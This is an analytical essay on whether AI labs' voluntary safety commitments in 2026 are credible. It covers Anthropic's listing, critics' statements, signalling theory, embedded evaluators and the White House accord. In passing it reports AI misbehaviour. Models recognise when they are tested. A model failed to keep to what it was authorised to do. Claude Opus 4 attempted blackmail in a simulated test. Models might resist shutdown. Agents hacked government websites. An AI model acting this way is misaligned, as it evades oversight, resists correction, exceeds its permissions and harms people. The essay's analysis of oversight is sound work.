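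In July, lab employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

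That reply did not really answer Coxon's accusation. A company can have the best safeguards in its industry and still be gambling, if nobody's safeguards are good enough. The policy was also a weaker defence than it would have been a year earlier, because Anthropic had removed the pause pledge in February. Anthropic also gave investors a reason not to rely on the tests. In the draft prospectus it was preparing at about this time, it told them that models may recognise when someone is testing them. Wang and Soni quote its conclusion that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

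Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, in the same week that the researchers' warnings reached the evening news. He argued that AI's abilities were growing faster than the industry's understanding of how to control them, mainly because AI was increasingly being used to help build its successors. Besides letting in outside evaluators, he proposed regulation in the United States and an international regime that would include China. Until such rules were in place, he wanted the labs to coordinate voluntarily, with a government waiver so that their talks would not break competition law.

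The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported a slowdown. President Trump did not, and told reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins." David Sacks replied that if Anthropic and OpenAI thought slowing down was important, they should do it themselves.

### What the labs gave up

Sacks's reply is a reasonable test of sincerity, and OpenAI had already done some of what he asked. In July it paused access to a model designed for long tasks because limited use inside the company had exposed failures that its tests had missed. It then wrote new tests, strengthened its safeguards, and restored limited access under monitoring, according to Direct Message News. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had taken a two-week break from some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, it said it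 would pause training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had further safeguards.

A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

This decision is the best evidence that OpenAI would lose business for the sake of safety, because it withheld an improved model while its main rival was ahead. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that this gave Anthropic clearly the best product on the market until OpenAI's next models appeared. But customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November.

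Outsiders could also see that OpenAI had not released GPT-6.1 Astra, but they had to take its word for most of the training pauses. OpenAI mostly stopped after something had gone wrong. Stopping then was responsible, but it also helped OpenAI avoid a second failure and possible lawsuits. The pauses show that OpenAI responded to failures, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger that had not yet embarrassed it.

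Anthropic did less in the same months. At the end of August it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But it released Opus 5.5 only ten days after Amodei's essay. Wang and Soni found a partial explanation in the draft prospectus, where Anthropic said that new models drive customers' use of Claude, and therefore revenue, and described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic had also said that in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. It announced a six-week delay to its next model only at the end of November, after the listing.

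Amodei had asked for the whole industry to slow down but had not promised to stop releasing models, so Opus 5.5 did not break his word. The analysis in the Hindustan Times concluded that none of his proposals would seriously hurt Anthropic's business, because its models were already good enough for the firms that provide most of its income. A pause might even help Anthropic if makers of cheaper open models had to stop too.

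That seems to conflict with what Anthropic told investors about its dependence on new models. Both can be right, because customers compare the models currently on sale. If every lab slows down together, the best model stays the best for longer and no lab loses much, but a lab that slows down alone may lose customers. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 fit this explanation. According to Mowshowitz, revenue growth fell to 45 per cent over three months, still very fast by ordinary standards, while users were comparing its models unfavourably with OpenAI's. Amodei's request for a joint slowdown therefore put little of Anthropic's business at risk, and his later decision to delay a model alone was a better sign that he meant it.

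On the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI no longer planned to list its shares in 2026, because with so much happening in safety it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". This was a small sacrifice, because OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. The remark also put pressure on Anthropic, which was about to list. Altman may have meant it sincerely and also enjoyed its effect on his rival.

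### Four readings of the same warnings

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios in July that talk of AI wiping out humankind was "complete nonsense", Direct Message News reports. He also hinted that certain firms would benefit from rules tailored to suit them, though he didn't name OpenAI or Anthropic. Huang has as much at stake as the labs do, since they would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips in a slowdown. He may still be right about extinction, because nothing the agents did in 2026 came close to demonstrating that AI could cause it. But a break-in has already happened, and people can worry about another one without expecting extinction.

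In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, the commentator Charles Wilcox (2026) accuses Anthropic of a long campaign to amplify fear and rig the industry's rules in its own interest. He argues that because Anthropic sells access to closed models, it gains from restrictions on open ones, which startups can use without paying it. He notes that Anthropic recruited former Biden administration officials, and that Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

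Wilcox makes a fair case that Anthropic's proposals would benefit Anthropic, but he is less consistent about the danger. He dismisses the company's warnings as "sci-fi", then cites a simulated test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of runs as a reason not to trust the company. If that result counts against Anthropic, it also gives some support to the warnings. Anthropic had published the figure itself, which illustrates a risk of being open. A lab that reports a bad result gives its critics evidence they would not have if it had never run the test.

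Coxon left Anthropic because he believed the warnings. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company in late September, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and they describe Coxon's view as similar. Hubinger and Coxon seem to disagree mainly about whether someone who fears that danger should work at Anthropic.

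Wilcox suspects that Coxon's protest was not spontaneous, because a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. But people who believe a catastrophe is coming have good reason to want publicity. Coxon criticised the company while he held a stake in it, shortly before its shares went on sale, and Mowshowitz reports that Coxon pledged to donate that stake. Greed is therefore an unlikely explanation for his forecast, though this doesn't show that the forecast is correct.

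Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further than Coxon. In *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed"), she writes that it is evil to try to build superintelligence without a scientific consensus on safety and the consent of the public. That objection applies to every leading lab, but she singles out Anthropic for spreading the idea that superintelligence can be safe so long as Anthropic builds it, which she calls "safety washing". She thinks a lab with a reputation for caution does extra harm because it makes the whole project look respectable.

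The remaining view is that the labs are sincere and have acted on their warnings. Amodei, the most prominent person who holds it, isn't neutral. Neither is Brad Gerstner, who quickly defended him and whose firm, Altimeter Capital, co-led Anthropic's latest private funding round. But some evidence for this view doesn't depend on either of them. OpenAI withheld a model, and Amodei had been warning about AI for years before his company had shares to sell. The National reported in November that Anthropic was also fighting the White House in court over restrictions on how the Defence Department could use its models. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given a large customer what it wanted.

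| Who | Is the danger grave? | Do the labs deserve trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | No | Not when they ask for rules that favour them |
| Wilcox | Anthropic exaggerates it | No |
| Coxon and Elmore | Yes | No |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes, at least Anthropic |

Wilcox and Elmore could make the same complaint about Anthropic's honesty while wanting opposite things from the government. If Anthropic stopped training new models tomorrow, Elmore would be delighted, but Wilcox would see no public benefit. Strong evidence that advanced models were safe would remove much of Elmore's objection but strengthen Wilcox's, because the rules Anthropic seeks would then have no justification.

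A lab can't easily satisfy both kinds of critic. Wilcox will see a louder warning as more marketing, and Elmore will see more reassurance as more safety washing. A pause is the one response that might impress both, because it costs money and reduces the danger that Elmore fears. Even then, Wilcox could say a rich company was buying a reputation, and Elmore could say a few weeks were not enough.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

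On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics from across the AI debate published a joint statement against the company. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised it. In its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center says only that it "joined" a coalition, although the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the center.

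*The MisAnthropic Statement* complains that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". Its signatories accuse the company of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that served its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company."

The National counted at least 80 signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Elmore also signed, as did Gary Marcus, who had accused the labs of routinely using scares and hype, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories disagreed on almost everything but all saw the danger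 of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

This alliance was possible because the signatories attribute the warning about recursive self-improvement to Anthropic without saying whether they believe it. Elmore can read the statement as a charge that Anthropic is endangering everyone, while Verdon can sign it because he objects to one company gathering so much power. The breadth of the list is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic doesn't depend on a particular view of AI, but it isn't evidence of whether the danger is real.

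The signatories did not examine any models either. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) points out that the letter criticises the company's conduct and is not a technical test. Some signatories also have competing interests. Wolf's company distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company.

Their charges vary in strength. Anthropic did weaken its safety pledges in February, but "quietly" is unfair, because it announced the new policy and published a comparison with the old one. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the Center for AI Safety alleges Anthropic tried to weaken proposed laws in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Wilcox makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic wants too much regulation. The company could have done both, by supporting rules that restrict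 its competitors and resisting those that restrict itself. To establish that, someone would need to check whom Anthropic's requested amendments to each bill helped.

### The prospectus and the listing

The charge that Anthropic is racing to build what it fears is based largely on its prospectus. Reuters saw a draft in late September, and the company published its filing on 26 October. About 80 of the draft's 261 main pages (31 per cent) covered risks, compared with 38 of 277 pages (14 per cent) in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist attempts to shut them down. It also mentioned the recent security incidents, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

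A long list of risks is not in itself a sign of unusual honesty. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies selling shares commonly describe every danger they can think of. They do so partly because investors find it harder to sue over a disclosed danger, and exaggerating a risk in a prospectus brings less legal trouble than leaving it out.

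Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic had played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as much like a normal company as it could. If he is right, the filing counts against Wilcox's theory, because a company that used fear to attract money should have stressed the danger most in the document it wrote for investors.

The signatories objected more to the "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Anthropic told investors that this cycle could give it an advantage over competitors. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and a signatory, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warned in public of uncontrollable systems, but in private were "pedal to the metal" on recursive self-improvement and boasted of it to investors as their "competitive advantage".

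Tegmark was right about the pitch, but it wasn't private, at least by November. Anthropic had published the filing more than three weeks earlier and had written publicly about Claude's part in building Claude since June. Anthropic also listed recursive self-improvement among the risks. It admitted that a flaw could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly to test properly. The filing therefore didn't expose a secret, unlike the leaked documents at OpenAI and Meta.

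It did show how important the plan was. Mowshowitz took recursive self-improvement to be the core of the business and thought Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. He also concluded that the company would do nothing on its own to slow the frontier except admit outside evaluators. That was hard to reconcile with a warning that the same technology might escape human control. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* describes Anthropic's attempt to do so by arguing that only powerful AI can deal with the threats from powerful AI, so making AI safer means making it stronger. A person who already thinks Anthropic is the most careful lab may accept that argument, but the signatories thought it showed that the company had mistaken its own success for the public good.

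Neither the risks nor the statement deterred investors. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50, 34 per cent above the $83 price Anthropic had set the day before, and the sale raised $81.3 billion. The rise doesn't show that investors trusted Anthropic on safety, because they could also profit from a company they considered reckless.

Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. Amodei addressed much the same charge in a message on the day of the listing, though he did not mention the statement in the passages quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

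Amodei has some protection from business pressure. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't force them to hurry. But Anthropic has agreed to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and it must pay for much of that even if it doesn't use it. A long pause would leave it with those bills and less new revenue to pay them.

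## What makes a voluntary safety commitment believable?

Amodei's promise not to hurry new models was easy to make, but keeping it could cost billions. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when a listener should believe a statement that anyone could make, and when a speaker will still want to keep a promise after circumstances change.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that carries the same direct consequences for the speaker whether it is true or false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed it in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one party knows something the other doesn't and sends a message to the other, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If their interests match perfectly, the speaker can tell the truth and be believed. As their interests diverge, the speaker can credibly convey only vaguer information, such as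 "the risk is high" instead of a figure, and eventually nothing.

Labs and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, so a lab's general warning may carry some information even when outsiders can't verify it. Their interests diverge more over whether a finished model is ready for sale, because the lab collects the revenue while other people bear much of the risk. A lab's statement that its safeguards are adequate therefore deserves less weight.

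A costly signal is an act that an honest party can manage but a dishonest one would find too burdensome to imitate. Michael Spence introduced the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his example. Employers can't observe an applicant's ability directly, but if able people find studying easier, a degree can reveal ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that being believed about safety is worth 10 to an AI company because it brings customers and lighter regulation. A blog post costs any company 0.1. Opening its test records to outsiders costs a careful company 6 in staff time and delay, but costs a careless company 14 because it must also fix the problems they find. Only the careful company gains from opening its records, so doing so is more believable than a blog post.

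| Act | Careful company gains | Careless company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 |
| Opening its records | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 14 = −4 |

Both companies will write the blog post, so a reader who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a company was careful should still think so after reading it. Only the careful company will open its records, so a reader who sees a company do that can conclude that it is careful.

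Expense alone does not make an act a good signal. If a donation to safety research cost each company 6, both would come out ahead and both would donate. The signal also fails if being believed becomes too valuable. If it were worth 15 instead of 10, the careless company would gain 1 by opening its records, and readers could no longer tell the two companies apart. An act that was convincing when labs were small research companies may be less convincing when a reputation for safety could help sell billions of dollars' worth of shares.

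When Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, Amodei replied with a list of what he saw as its sacrifices. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he cited Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law, its very strict filters on biology, the delayed release of Mythos, its clash with the Defence Department, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a recent 5 per cent stock contribution to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a good deal by doing these things. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them.

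The items on his list differ in strength as evidence. One is an essay, which is similar to the blog post in the example. The biology filters are better evidence because they turn away some paying customers and outsiders can test whether they work. Refusing Chinese customers also loses revenue, but it reflects Anthropic's view of national security more than the safety of its models.

Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. These acts are also costly, and they suggest that Anthropic is determined to keep building more powerful models.

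### Why promises decay

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even a sincere promise may not last. A plan that is best when announced may no longer be best when it has to be carried out. In one of their examples, a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain may announce that it won't pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, protecting them makes sense, and builders who foresee this will ignore the announcement.

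Suppose a lab promises to pause if its precautions fall short, and breaking that promise would do the lab 5 units of harm through lost trust, staff and customers. If pausing would do it 2 units of harm, the lab is better off by 3 keeping its word, but if pausing would do it 20, the lab is better off by 15 breaking it. The promise is believable only while pausing would do the lab less than 5 units of harm.

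A pause is likely to cost a lab most when its models are most capable, because customers will pay most for them and rivals may be close behind. Those models are also the most likely to need better precautions. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge fits this pattern. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model that autumn shows that a lab will sometimes accept a delay of several weeks, but it is weak evidence of what a lab would do if safety required a delay of several years.

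The example also assumes that people find out when a lab breaks its word. If they would notice only 30 per cent of the time, the expected loss falls:

0.3 × 5 = 1.5

The lab would now gain by abandoning even the pause that costs 2.

A government could make the promise more believable by adding a fine. If outsiders always noticed a breach, any fine above 15 would be enough to protect the pause that costs 20, because the lab would lose that amount as well as the original 5. If they noticed only 30 per cent of breaches, the fine would have to be much larger:

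20 / 0.3 − 5 ≈ 62

Thorough inspections and severe penalties achieve little without each other, because a company loses little by breaking a commitment if nobody can detect the breach or if the penalty is trivial.

Another solution is to reduce the sacrifice a pause requires. A joint pause might reduce it from 20 to 4 for each lab, and the original loss of 5 would then be enough. This is the best economic argument for Amodei's request for a joint slowdown, although each lab would still need to be able to check that the others have stopped.

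### How well companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined how well all sixteen had kept the commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting employees who might steal model weights. They searched each company's public documents for evidence, and two of the researchers scored every answer separately. These two agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

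The sixteen companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Meta and Amazon each scored 67 per cent, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The table gives four labs' scores on each commitment and the average for all sixteen.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
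| Marking AI-made images and sound | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Testing models for dangers | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
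| Protecting model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 17% or 23% |

The last average has two values because the paper's summary and detailed tables give different scores for Palantir. In the summary, Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 per cent and list Palantir among eleven companies with a score of zero. In the detailed tables, Palantir has full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent and leaves ten companies with zero. Either way, this commitment had the lowest score.

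The high score for marking AI-made content is misleading. Half of the companies did not make models that produce images or sound, and most of those companies got full credit because they had no such content to mark.

All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. The theory of cheap talk would predict something like this, because describing a model's abilities also advertises it, while a safety evaluation may reveal something that puts customers off.

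The main limit of these scores is that they measure only what companies disclose. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish any. A company may protect its weights well but not describe its defences, because a description could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had disclosed something, so others could probably disclose more without much danger.

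The method can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. Eight months after the researchers stopped collecting evidence, Reuters published the leaked rules that let Meta's chatbots flirt with children.

The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The members may have been doing more of this work before they made the commitments.

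The next large set of promises came from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, again including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and developers from countries such as France, South Korea and China. The central promise was to publish a safety framework. According to Williams and Freund, only twelve companies had one by early 2026, so at least four of the signatories did not.

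Publishing a framework is also an easy test to pass, because a company can write a weak one or weaken it later, as Zhu's comparison of successive versions showed. A harder test is whether an outside expert agrees with the conclusions a company reaches under its framework. Mowshowitz reports a 2026 case in which METR questioned the methods behind a risk report but agreed that the risk was low, which supports the company's conclusion more than its methods.

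### The case for voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments can come much sooner than law. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and California's law on such frameworks did not take effect until January 2026. If developers had waited for legislators, outsiders would have had no written standard to hold them to in those years. People could complain when Anthropic ended its pause pledge only because the company had published the pledge.

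Williams and Freund note that the early frameworks also gave legislators in California, New York and the European Union something to build on. Companies could try different approaches and discover which ones didn't work, such as capability thresholds that nobody could measure. Those thresholds would have been harder to correct if legislators had written them into a statute in 2023.

Some voluntary checks have worked well. Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct power to regulate companies, but companies gave it access even though no law required them to. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the institute found.

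Legal duties can also make organisations less ambitious. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes.

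The danger is that promises can replace law instead of preparing for it. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment may make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. A company that writes the first draft of a rule can also write it to suit itself. In autumn 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

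### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman endorsed the idea. These evaluators could make a broken promise much easier to notice, since they might see internal models and unpublished test results. But Anthropic admitted that there were "as yet, no standards" for what they should see or how they should report it, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report.

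Anthropic's first choice included staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for their work directly. It said it would prefer governments or a common fund to provide the money in the long run, but that the work was too urgent to wait. METR and other non-profits were discussing using their own money to try out parts of the scheme.

Payment matters because an evaluator may want to be hired again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws about auditors, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Even an evaluator who takes no money may worry about losing access. METR says it accepted no payment for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but it still needed OpenAI's permission to see the records.

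Another problem is that the evaluators are small. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, although it said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. An organisation with several large donors can more easily risk offending one lab, but it will still struggle to examine several companies that each employ thousands of people and release new models every few weeks.

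Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who was right without knowing what the employees shared. But if staff believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, embedded evaluators will learn less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

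Conrad Stosz objects to how labs want to arrange these checks. He used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests advanced models. He told the Associated Press, in a report the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), that the companies were promising to write their own audit rules and choose who would grade them, rather than asking for more oversight by CAISI. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluator that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he was criticising an arrangement that could bring his employer business.

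A company that chooses its own evaluator can influence the evaluation before it begins. It can avoid organisations that have embarrassed other companies, or ask only questions it expects to have reassuring answers. Transluce had recently revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. A lab that could pick any evaluator might prefer one less interested in publishing such findings.

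The labs can reply that the government office is too weak to do the job. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the office receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader in November, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Transformer says the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments in June. A company that relied on this office would have trouble showing the public the office's conclusions.

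Stosz's description is also a little unfair to OpenAI, which by August had asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. By the end of November, Amodei had moved further. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), citing Axios, says he proposed mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, with embedded evaluators. He also suggested that companies pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and said the government might be given power to block training or releases. A government with that power could stop a company from abandoning a costly pause, but it would need people who could judge when a pause was necessary.

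These proposals still left most of the details open. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had asked for by early November and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September about how to protect evaluators' independence, Jefferson Public Radio reports. They wanted evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that a company admit several groups at once and give each the same access as its own safety staff. A group that ignored a problem to please the company would then risk being contradicted by another that had examined the same records.

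A technically impressive audit can still tell the public very little. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits. Google wanted to keep the model weights secret, and AVERI wanted to keep its test questions secret so Google couldn't prepare for them. Both sides approved the software in advance, then sent the encrypted weights and questions to a sealed part of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

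This solved a problem for evaluators, who often have to choose between showing a company their questions and not testing its model at all. But AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. Although the test may have helped Google improve Gemini, it gave everyone else no new reason to believe what Google says about the model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, it is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises to:

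- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who checks the same thing;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

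Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the accord "should give people more confidence" that the technology would work as intended. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because every signatory now accepts an outside audit of its controls. A board committee may also find it harder to claim it didn't know about a problem after an auditor has reported it to them.

But each company can choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They will meet to develop standards, so the companies being audited will help decide what counts as passing. None of the four promises requires them to publish an auditor's findings.

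Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role, and let the public verify them. The accord does poorly by these standards. The companies promised "robust" controls without defining the word. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as companies that mainly train models. The public has no way to know whether an auditor found a serious failure.

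Trump called the agreement "morally binding", so in practice a company that ignores it risks its reputation but not a fine. In the earlier example, that reputational damage is the loss of 5. If the auditor reports only to the board, the public may never hear of a breach, so the expected loss is even smaller. The agreement could therefore support precautions that cost little, but outsiders shouldn't rely on it to make a company accept a long and expensive pause.

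The signatories accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws". Claims Journal reports that, for the moment, they had agreed to the measures in place of new federal rules. In the Quinnipiac poll published the day after the signing, 91 per cent of Americans thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI, and 81 per cent wanted safety to come before innovation. The interviews ended two days before the signing, so respondents were not judging the accord itself, but their answers suggest that many people wanted something firmer than voluntary commitments.

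The labs were also working on a standards body like the one Hassabis had proposed in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as a self-regulatory organisation. Rubio-Licht adds that it would test advanced models before release, and that the talks began before the September warnings. The labs modelled their plan on the body that oversees American brokers, which can fine and expel its members and is supervised by a government agency. An AI standards body that companies could leave whenever they liked would have little in common with the brokers' body.

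### Auditors under the law

Some legislators want to license the auditors. Under a proposal from Fathom, a policy non-profit, the government would set safety standards and license private "independent verification organisations" to check whether developers meet them. Developers who chose to take part would gain some protection from lawsuits, and an organisation that did its job badly could lose its licence.

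The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026, provides for AI auditors outside the labs. An article in Fortune (2026) supports the bill because it would create a profession of such auditors, whereas most of the expertise is now inside the labs. OpenAI has backed this part of the bill, and Fathom helped to draft it.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that such a market would favour auditors who are fast and cheap. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant agency if they disliked a rating. The government had certified these agencies too. An honest agency would have lost customers at once, while the penalty for bad ratings came years later and was never large enough to threaten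 the firm.

An auditor in that position has the same problem as a lab that promised to pause. Being strict costs it money now, while any harm to it from being careless would come much later. Licences alone will not fix this unless the regulator can discover bad audits quickly. Letting someone other than the lab choose and pay the auditor would address the cause more directly. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

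Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after leaving OpenAI, argues in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that insurers could also put pressure on companies by demanding an audit before covering a lab or a business that relies heavily on AI. An insurer has to pay if the auditor misses something, so it has a reason to want a strict auditor. However, AVERI's funders include a company that works in AI insurance.

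An audit also needs consequences. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools to support them. An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw may have no power to delay the release, so someone else must be able to order the repair.

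In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that sets standards for verification organisations and another that creates a register of AI auditors. He left the harder question of whether to require embedded evaluators at the most advanced labs to a group of experts, who were due to advise in November. Illinois's SB 315 also deals with audits, and the same questions about who chooses and pays the auditor apply there.

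### What a breach costs under existing laws

SB 53 (California's main AI safety law), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all set penalties for breaking safety rules for advanced models. The table compares them with the voluntary arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can check | Who chooses the checker | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Invited outsiders | The company | Reputation, if the evaluators can publish |
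| White House accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company | Reputation |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, with help from incident reports and whistleblowers | The state | Up to $1 million per violation |
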